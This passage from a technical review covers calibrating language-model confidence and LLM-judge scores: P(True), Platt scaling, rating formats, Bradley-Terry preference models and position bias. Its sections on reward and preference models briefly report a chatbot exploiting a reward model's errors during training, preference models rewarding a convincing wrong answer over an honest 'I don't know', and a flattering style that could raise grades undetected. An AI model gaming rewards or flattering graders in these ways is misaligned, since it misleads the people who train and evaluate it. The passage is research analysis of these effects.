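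Xie and colleagues tested five open-weight models from recent families on seven tasks. On three of them (school mathematics, trivia, and trivia with documents supplied), the model wrote an answer and then judged it with "yes" or "no". AUROC on these three tasks ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, so the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. ECE ranged from 0.026 to 0.411, and was lowest where the models were nearly always right and highest on trivia without documents.

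The scores were very uneven. The table sorts Qwen3-4B's trivia answers into ten equal-sized groups, from lowest score to highest, before and after the supervised fine-tuning described below.

| Group | Score before | Right before | Score after | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 17% | 0.119 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 21% | 0.169 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.234 | 24% | 0.228 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.977 | 34% | 0.312 | 23% |
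| 5 | 1.000 | 45% | 0.457 | 44% |
| 6 | 1.000 | 59% | 0.644 | 64% |
| 7 | 1.000 | 74% | 0.784 | 81% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 82% | 0.860 | 91% |
| 9 | 1.000 | 91% | 0.906 | 96% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 94% | 0.938 | 98% |

Before fine-tuning, six of the ten groups had an average score that rounds to 1.000, although their accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. The scores in these groups differ only in later decimal places, but those differences still rank the answers usefully. They are easier to see in the log-odds, where 0.9996 becomes 7.8 and 0.99999 becomes 11.5. Anyone recalibrating such scores should therefore save the log-probabilities of the two tokens and fit Platt scaling to their difference, because rounding the probabilities first would lose most of the information.

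Temperature scaling alone couldn't correct these scores, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Here the score passes 0.5 between the third and fourth groups, where only 24 to 34% of the answers are right, so the correction also needs an intercept.

Xie and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on labelled examples with ordinary log loss. The examples included the model's own right and wrong answers, each labelled with the correct verdict. Average ECE over the seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. On the three tasks where the model judged its own answers, average ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.049. Reinforcement learning on the same data left average ECE at 0.135, and preference training left it at 0.117, which fits the account of proper losses in the previous section.

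The rise in AUROC shows that fine-tuning did more than rescale the scores, since a recalibration function that preserves their order can't change AUROC. But the 5,000 training examples for each task came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so the results don't show whether the improvement would carry over to new tasks. Xie and colleagues also didn't test how much fitting Platt scaling to the same labels would have reduced ECE.

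Smooth confidence scores are useful because they let a system control how often it looks things up. In one experiment, a system answered trivia questions and looked up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.90 increased the share of questions looked up only from 21.5% to 30.6%, because few scores lay in between. With the fine-tuned model, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain that came from looking up documents for every question.

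### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

Special markers separate a chat model's turns from the user's, so the model can distinguish text it wrote from text someone else wrote, which a pretrained model usually can't do. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests whether this distinction affects how a model judges an answer, by placing the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's message and then asking whether it is correct.

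P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's turn than when it appeared in the user's, and ECE was 0.098 higher. The difference in P(True) ranged from 7 points for Qwen3-30B to 31 for Gemma-3-4B, and was about 8 for GPT-5.2. If sycophancy had been the main cause, P(True) would have been higher for answers in the user's turn.

The researchers placed every option in the model's turn, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the higher confidence can't come from the model picking answers it already rated as likely. The same pattern appeared on school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on the MMLU questions without listed options. Across these tests, average P(True) differed by 7.5 to 19.5 points.

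The remedy is to put the model's answer in the user's message before asking whether it is correct. This takes no extra computation and needs no labels. It lowered P(True) for all six open-weight models, though it barely changed Qwen3-4B's ECE on MMLU. Xie and colleagues' example of their method leaves the answer in the model's own turn, so this bias may account for some of the overconfidence they found.

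### Stated confidence and contrastive scores

In 2023, asking a model to state its confidence seemed to give better calibration than asking it whether an answer was true. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068 on trivia questions, compared with 0.164 for the probability of "true" and 0.140 for agreement among its answers. The three methods ranked in the same order on science questions and on TruthfulQA.

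One study estimated the probability of "true" by sampling ChatGPT's replies, because its token probabilities weren't available. If all the sampled replies are "true", the estimate is exactly 1, and no temperature can lower it. This may be why temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ChatGPT's verdicts only from 0.164 to 0.159. In a later study by Wang and colleagues, reading the probability directly gave an AUROC of 0.73 on questions with one right answer, while estimating it from sampled verdicts gave 0.68.

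In the 2026 studies, which had access to the models' probabilities, P(True) did better than stated percentages. On the MMLU options in the earlier table, the chat models' average ECE was 0.288 for P(True) and 0.608 for stated percentages. This probably overstates the advantage of P(True) in ordinary use, because three quarters of those options were wrong, which heavily penalises models that habitually state high confidence. Wang and colleagues tested confidence in a model's own answers. On questions with one right answer, Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence averaged 95%, with an AUROC of 0.58. P(True) was also overconfident, but less so, and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

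Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, turn the question around. They don't ask how likely "true" is after a claim. They ask how likely the text of the claim is after a prompt that introduces a factual statement, and how likely it is after one that introduces a false statement. The score is the sigmoid of

[ln p(claim | "factual") − ln p(claim | "false")] / number of tokens

A rare name or an awkward phrase lowers both probabilities by a similar amount, which cancels much of its effect. Srey and colleagues prove a bound on the calibration error that tightens as the errors in the two log-probabilities become more correlated.

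They tested the method on short true and false statements in eight languages, using 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average results were:

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of "true" | 0.339 | 0.379 | 0.591 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 |
| Contrastive score | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |

Normalising P(True) improved all three measures. The contrastive score was better calibrated than normalised P(True) but separated true statements from false ones no better. Despite its low ECE, its Brier score was 0.241, only slightly better than the 0.250 from always answering 0.5, since about half the statements were true. Normalised P(True) had a worse Brier score than that constant answer.

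Dividing by the number of tokens helps explain this. Suppose a ten-token claim is e² times as likely after the "factual" prompt as after the "false" one. The division lowers its score from 0.88 to 0.55. Scores this close to 0.5 have a low ECE on a balanced set even if they carry little information. The signal was stronger in English, where the contrastive score had an AUROC of 0.78 and a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.74 and 0.266 for normalised P(True).

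### When the share of right answers changes

About half the statements in that test were true, as were about half the options in the true-or-false test by Kadavath and colleagues. In ordinary use, the share of correct answers equals the accuracy of their source. This share can be above 90% on school mathematics and below 20% on hard factual questions, and scores that are calibrated at one share generally aren't calibrated at another.

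Suppose a model gives a P(True) of 0.8 to 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are right, 200 right answers and 50 wrong ones receive this score. The score is calibrated, because 80% of those answers are right. Now suppose only 200 of the 1,000 answers are right, while the model, the prompt and the distributions of scores for right and wrong answers stay the same. Then 80 right answers and 80 wrong ones receive a score of 0.8, so the probability that an answer with this score is right falls to 0.5.

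In general, if π is the share of right answers,

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[π_new / (1 − π_new)] − ln[π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Going from a half to a fifth subtracts ln 4, or 1.39, from the log-odds of every score.

| Score calibrated where half are right | Corrected score where a fifth are right |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 |

The correction preserves the order of the scores, so AUROC doesn't change, but decisions made at a fixed threshold do. Someone who accepts answers above 0.9 and sends the rest to a reviewer would need to raise the threshold to 0.973 for the uncorrected score.

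Srey and colleagues tested this kind of shift on their contrastive score by varying the share of false statements from 10% to 90%. ECE rose from about 0.1 on balanced data to 0.4 in the most extreme case. Adding the right constant to the log-odds lowered ECE to as little as 0.04 without retraining.

Finding the right constant takes some labels, but not many. If 20% of the answers in the new task are correct, a hundred labelled answers estimate that share with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Examples in the prompt may partly replace these labels. When Kadavath and colleagues gave no examples from the task, they used a fixed prompt with three true answers and three false ones. Twenty random examples from the task would also show roughly how often its answers are right, which may be why they improved calibration more than discrimination.

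The formula is exact only if the score distributions for right and wrong answers each stay the same. Harder questions may break this condition by producing more convincing mistakes. If 20% of the wrong answers, rather than 10%, now received a score of 0.8, there would be 160 wrong answers for every 80 right ones at that score, and the correct probability would be 0.33, not 0.5. A model might also give lower scores on harder questions without any adjustment, in which case the full correction would go too far. With a few hundred labelled answers from the new task, refitting both the slope and the intercept of Platt scaling is safer than relying on the formula.

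## Yes-or-no verdicts, ratings and comparisons from language model judges

Developers often ask a language model to grade responses with no answer key, such as essays or advice. They use the grades from this "judge" to compare models, pick the best of several responses, filter training data, or reward a model during training. A ranking is enough to pick the best response, but developers need a calibrated probability to decide which cases are doubtful enough to send to a person.

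### Five formats, one response

Suppose a child asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. Response A is accurate and clear, except that it mentions "scattering" without explaining it. A developer can ask a language model judge whether A is good, how good it is from 1 to 5, or whether it is better than Response B. The developer can then use the judge's printed reply or read the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible replies.

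| Format | Probabilities of the judge's replies | Score for A |
|---|---|---|
| Printed verdict | "yes" 0.80, "no" 0.20 | 1 |
| Probability of "yes" | the same | 0.80 |
| Printed rating | 2: 0.05, 3: 0.20, 4: 0.55, 5: 0.20 | 4 |
| Probability-weighted rating | the same | 3.9 |
| Choice between A and B | "A" 0.70, "B" 0.30 | 1 if printed, 0.70 as a probability |

The weighted rating multiplies each rating by its probability and adds the results:

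2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.9

The printed scores in the table are for the judge's most probable reply. If the judge samples its reply instead, it will print "no" one time in five and give a rating of 4 only 55% of the time.

Suppose the judge gives Response B a 0.72 probability of "yes" and a weighted rating of 3.7. B's printed verdict of "yes" and printed rating of 4 are the same as A's, but the probabilities put A ahead. A developer who reads the probability can therefore get a score anywhere between 0 and 1 from a binary question, instead of only 0 or 1.

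Not all of these scores can be calibrated as they stand. A weighted rating of 3.9 isn't a probability. When a judge is asked whether a response is good, the probability of "yes" can be calibrated only after someone defines "good", for example as "most readers would be satisfied". In a comparison, the event being predicted is clearer: a person would choose response A over response B. Most of the evidence on ratings and verdicts is therefore about how well they rank responses, and most of the evidence on calibration comes from comparisons.

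### Printed ratings and token probabilities

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues asked twelve judges to rate two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, one that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. Every judge rated each response ten times, with random sampling. Even for the most consistent judges, only 70 to 80% of ratings matched the judge's most common rating for that response. For the least consistent, 40 to 50% did.

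The ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, preferred responses often averaged above 8, and two of the strongest judges gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same rating in 42.5%. A scale of 1 to 10 reduced the ties to 27.1%. Girrbach and colleagues call these ratings poorly calibrated, but they measured the spread of the ratings, not whether they matched any observed frequency.

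They then compared printed ratings with scores read from the judges' probabilities. They measured how often the preferred response in a pair got the higher score, averaging over ten benchmarks and breaking ties between printed ratings at random. They also measured how closely both kinds of score correlated with reference ratings from people or GPT-4.

| Judge | Pairs: printed rating | Pairs: "yes" | Pairs: weighted | Correlation: printed rating | Correlation: "yes" | Correlation: weighted |
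|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Weighted ratings were best for three of these four judges but failed for Qwen3 14B, and the probability of "yes" beat the printed rating for only two of the four. These results are less uniform than the paper's claim that both kinds of probability score consistently match or beat printed ratings on pairs.

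For every judge in the table, the probability of "yes" correlated less strongly with the reference ratings than the printed rating did. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as with Qwen3-4B's judgments of its own trivia answers in the previous section. Bunching at the two ends lowers an ordinary correlation, even if the scores are in a good order. When the judges ranked 22 responses to each prompt, a test of order alone, the probability of "yes" did about as well as printed ratings for three of the judges and somewhat worse for Selene-1. Using the probability as the score removes ties, but it doesn't guarantee that scores are evenly spread or more informative.

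A judge must also be able to answer in the required form. Prometheus, a small model fine-tuned to write evaluations, didn't follow prompts that asked for only a "yes" or a number, and its probability scores were useless. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the judge's internal activations, still picked the preferred response in 73% of pairs. Probes need training pairs, but Girrbach and colleagues got similar results without human labels by pairing responses from strong models with responses from weak ones.

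### When most of the top scores are tied

Ties matter most when a developer keeps only the best response to each prompt. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges use five formats to score 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts, and always took the judge's most probable printed reply. The table below shows the results for one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column gives the share of prompts for which the top-scoring response was also one that GPT-4 had rated best. Choosing at random would give 36%.

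| Format | Chance that two random responses tie | Prompts with a tied top score | Top choice agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50% | 78% | 51% |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 24% | 60% | 58% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 14% | 45% | 61% |
| Comparisons of every pair | 7% | 5% | 54% |

With binary verdicts, the top score was tied in 77 to 78% of prompts for all three judges. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. A tie rate of 50% means that the judge accepted about half of all responses. If it accepts each of four responses independently with probability 0.5, there is a single winner only when it accepts exactly one. The probability of that is 4 × 0.5⁴ = 0.25, so the top score is tied 75% of the time.

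On the 0-to-100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 different values, and between 75% and 99.6% of their scores were multiples of five. If a judge used k levels equally often, two randomly chosen responses would tie with probability 1/k, so a tie rate of 14% corresponds to about seven equally used levels. By this measure, the 0-to-100 scale was equivalent to seven to ten equally used levels, and the 1-to-5 scale to three to four.

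The usual rank correlation can hide this problem. Suppose the true order of three responses is a, b, c, and a binary judge accepts a and b. The judge orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third. Kendall's τ_a, which divides by all three pairs, is 2/3. Kendall's τ_b, a popular version that adjusts for ties, is 0.82, even though a developer looking for the best response would have to choose between a and b at random and would pick a only half the time. For DeepSeek, binary verdicts were the best format by τ_b and the worst by τ_a. The section on recalibration describes a similar advantage that ECE gave histogram binning.

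Gondara and colleagues also fine-tuned 66 small models on data chosen by these methods. Judge-selected data often did better than random data, but no format clearly beat the others. Models trained on data chosen by binary verdicts scored below those trained on data chosen by 1-to-5 ratings in all twelve comparisons, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise in this study.

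All of this evidence is about ranking and printed replies. Gondara and colleagues point out that reading the model's probabilities would make even the binary format effectively continuous. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025) compared probabilities with printed verdicts, using a small reasoning model to judge whether database queries were correct. The model scored a correct query above an incorrect one in 51.3% of pairs when its score was the probability of "true", but in only 34.5% when its score was the printed verdict, because tied pairs counted as failures. Random scores would also achieve about 51.3%, so the probabilities broke ties but added little information. When the system used the scores to choose a query, switching from probabilities to printed verdicts reduced the share of questions it got right only from 56.0% to 55.2%.

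Printed verdicts may also be less reliable measurements. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the variation in a judge's scores reflected real differences between responses, in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Of five criteria for grading dialogue, the least reliable was a binary one, whether the reply was understandable, with reliability of 0.34 to 0.53 across seven judges. The other binary criterion, whether the reply used the facts supplied, had reliability of 0.70 to 0.73, so the number of options wasn't the only cause. Changing the other three criteria from a three-point scale to a five-point scale raised reliability, but a seven-point scale didn't consistently raise it further.

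### What a pass-or-fail reward hides

A judge's verdicts can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) examines what a developer can learn from these verdicts about how the trained model is changing. He assumes that the judge has an underlying score for each criterion and reports "pass" when that score exceeds a fixed cutoff.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a mean 0.5 above the cutoff and a standard deviation of 1. Then 69% of responses pass. If training doubles every score's distance from the cutoff, the mean is 1 above it and the standard deviation is 2. No score has crossed the cutoff, so 69% still pass and the reward is unchanged, although the failures are now twice as far below the cutoff. Adding a second cutoff, one unit below the first, gives three grades:

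| Grade | Before the stretch | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 69% | 69% |
| Partly met | 24% | 15% |
| Not met | 7% | 16% |

Merging the lower two grades into "fail" would hide the change again. Cole proves that if the scores are bell-shaped both before and after training, two fixed cutoffs per criterion rule out a hidden stretch of this kind. He tested this on a judge that graded mathematics and science answers on seven criteria, stretching one criterion at a time. Using three grades revealed all 14 stretches, which the pass-or-fail verdicts had hidden. At a stretch of 1.5 times, a statistical test given both distributions would detect the change from 1,024 answers at least 96.5% of the time.

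He therefore recommends at least three grades, for example rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Finer scales also make the stretch detectable, but no scale is fine enough to detect a change that affects grades exactly as a general improvement would. For example, a more flattering style might raise the grades on every criterion in the same proportions as better work. In one constructed case, two sets of answers had identical grades although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points.

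These were deliberate constructions, and searches through four sets of candidate answers found no natural change that was completely hidden. The model of general improvement also failed on a medical benchmark. The theorem isn't about calibration, either. A three-grade reward reveals more about the responses, but unlike the Brier term in the section on language model training, it doesn't reward accurate confidence.

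### Turning comparisons into probabilities

When people compare two responses, they answer a two-way question. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns many such answers into one score per response. If A has score r_A and B has score r_B, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2.1 and B scores 0.7, the gap is 1.4 and A beats B with probability 0.80. If a third response, C, scores −0.3, then B beats C with probability 0.73 and A beats C with probability 0.92. The model uses one score per response for every comparison, so it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

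A reward model, also called a preference model, is a network trained to produce these scores, usually for reinforcement learning. Training minimises −ln P(preferred response wins), the log loss of a yes-or-no event, so the probabilities of winning are natural candidates for calibration. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score has no meaning as a probability. Adding 5 to every score would leave the gaps between scores, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged.

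Comparisons can also replace stated confidence. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed a model two questions with its own answers and asked which answer it was more confident about. They used Bradley-Terry and similar methods to turn many such choices into a confidence score for each question. They then measured how accurate five models were when allowed to skip their least confident answers. Comparisons improved this measure by an average of 3.5% over asking for a confidence directly. In an earlier study, GPT-4 gave the same confidence, 0.9, to half the questions, so part of the advantage probably comes from avoiding ties.

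Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, did the same for yes-or-no classification. They asked which of two sentences was more acceptable, rather than whether a single sentence was grammatical, and updated each sentence's score after every comparison, as in chess ratings. GPT-4o-mini's scores had an AUROC of 0.93. Accuracy with Llama 3.2 3B rose from 63% to 80%, though this comparison favours the tournament because they used the best round and the best cutoff for each experiment. Neither study shows that the scores are calibrated. A sentence's score depends on the other sentences in the tournament, so turning it into a probability of "grammatical" would require labelled examples.

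### Binary labels and ranked preferences

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared preference models with models trained only to imitate good examples, using two kinds of data. In binary data, each item is right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests. In ranked data, items have many levels of quality, such as summaries of an article. The preference models, trained on pairs of items from each kind of data, were far better than the imitation models at choosing between items on ranked data, but only about as good on binary data. One reason is that imitating only the best examples discards the information in the middling ones, and this loss is greater when quality has many levels.

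The result was reversed for an earlier stage of training. Before fine-tuning on a small dataset, Askell and colleagues trained the models on millions of public comparisons, such as answers with more and fewer votes on a question site. They turned each comparison, "A is better than B", into two binary ones, which trained the model to score the label "good" above "bad" for A and "bad" above "good" for B. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, these models were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the original comparisons. After 5,000 pairs, the difference was about 2 points. The researchers suggest that a model trained on a detailed ranking has to unlearn it when a new task ranks things differently. Both findings are about accuracy, and the study used the same pairwise loss throughout, so it doesn't show that a binary question gives better-calibrated scores.

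### How well calibrated preferences are

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured calibration by grouping pairs of responses according to the gap between their scores, then checking how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. If a model is calibrated, people should choose that response 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. Models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness matched the expected rates very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

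The preference models' calibration got worse at high scores, and reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to get high scores. To see how this affected training, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained two preference models on separate halves of the data and used one as the reward. The two gave similar scores early in the chatbot's training. Later, the reward model gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the chatbot was exploiting errors specific to the reward model.

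Here too, the preference models predict which answer a crowdworker will choose, not which answer is true. A preference model can therefore predict people's choices accurately and still reward a wrong answer that people find convincing. In one test, the preference models strongly favoured a detailed but subtly wrong explanation of US elections over an honest "I don't know".

*Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced some of the human choices with a model's. It showed a pretrained language model two responses, labelled A and B, and asked which was less harmful. The normalised probabilities of the two letters became the training targets for a preference model. With a target t for A, the loss is

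−t ln P(A beats B) − (1 − t) ln P(B beats A)

which is lowest when P(A beats B) = t. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.70, the best gap between the scores is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. If the target is rounded to 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the preference model learns to be certain about a comparison that the judge found doubtful. These soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. The researchers suspect that this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and a check on a separate set of comparisons supported that.

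The advantage disappeared when the judge reasoned in writing before choosing. The reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the probability of the final letter was close to 0 or 1. Clamping the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results. This caps the preference model's confidence, but nearly every target becomes 0.4 or 0.6, so the labels are almost binary again.

Judges that reason first are now common, so their confidence has to come from elsewhere. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared three sources. The judge could state its confidence, it could give ten verdicts whose agreement served as the confidence, or a linear probe trained with the Brier score could estimate from its internal activations whether the verdict was right. Some of the resulting ECEs are:

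| Judge | Test | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 32B | Human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes did well on human preferences, which they had been trained on, and used about a tenth of the computation of repeated verdicts. They were underconfident on RewardBench, an easier set of comparisons that the judges usually get right. The previous section described a similar problem, in which calibrated scores became miscalibrated when the share of right answers changed.

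Choice probabilities can also be poorly calibrated without any such shift. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared token probabilities with stated probabilities on 490 pairs. When the token probability for the first response averaged 0.98, that response won only 61% of the time. Across five bands of scores, the average gap between probability and win rate was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. The win rate was 57% in the second-lowest band of token probabilities but 36% in the second-highest, so stretching or shrinking the scores would not have corrected them.

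*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models' calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy on a standard benchmark. A developer who needs the probabilities, and not just which response wins, should therefore measure calibration separately.

### A preference for one position

Judges often favour the response in a particular position, much as a model answering "true" or "false" can favour one option letter. The remedy is similar: in *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) show the judge the two responses in both orders and average the probabilities. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, the average is 0.60. If the judge printed only its verdicts, each response would win once, and the slight preference for A would be lost. *SCOPE* found that uncertainty computed from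 the average was better calibrated and better at identifying wrong verdicts than standard measures of confidence.

Position bias varies greatly between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on each pair of responses in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, and was generally smaller for reasoning and frontier models. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that swapping the responses led to inconsistent decisions 31.4% of the time on average across eight judges, and at least 24.4% of the time for each judge. A judge can often be inconsistent and still have no overall bias, if its inconsistent decisions favour the first response as often as the second.

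The direction of position bias also varies between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in both orderings for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for one. Gondara and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B tended to favour the second position and Nemotron the first. When the two responses were identical, Qwen called a tie 99.6% of the time and Nemotron 42.3%.

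This bias at least partly explains why comparing every pair agreed with GPT-4 less often than the 0-to-100 scale did, despite producing far fewer ties. The response listed first was shown first in all of its comparisons, and Nemotron chose it from among four candidates 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Swapping the order in half of the comparisons would have prevented this.

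*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position bias occurs mostly when the two responses are close in quality. A bias of 0.5 in log-odds can reverse a preference of 0.3 but not one of 2. A judge may therefore rank very different responses well even if it often changes its verdict on similar ones. The paper also found that overall measures of bias only weakly predicted ranking quality.

Rating a single response can have the same problem, because the prompt lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position. Developers who have human judgments can also correct such biases by recalibrating the judge. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration, described in the first section, to the judge's confidence that people prefer the first answer. This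 reduced known biases on five datasets and improved the judge's overall performance.
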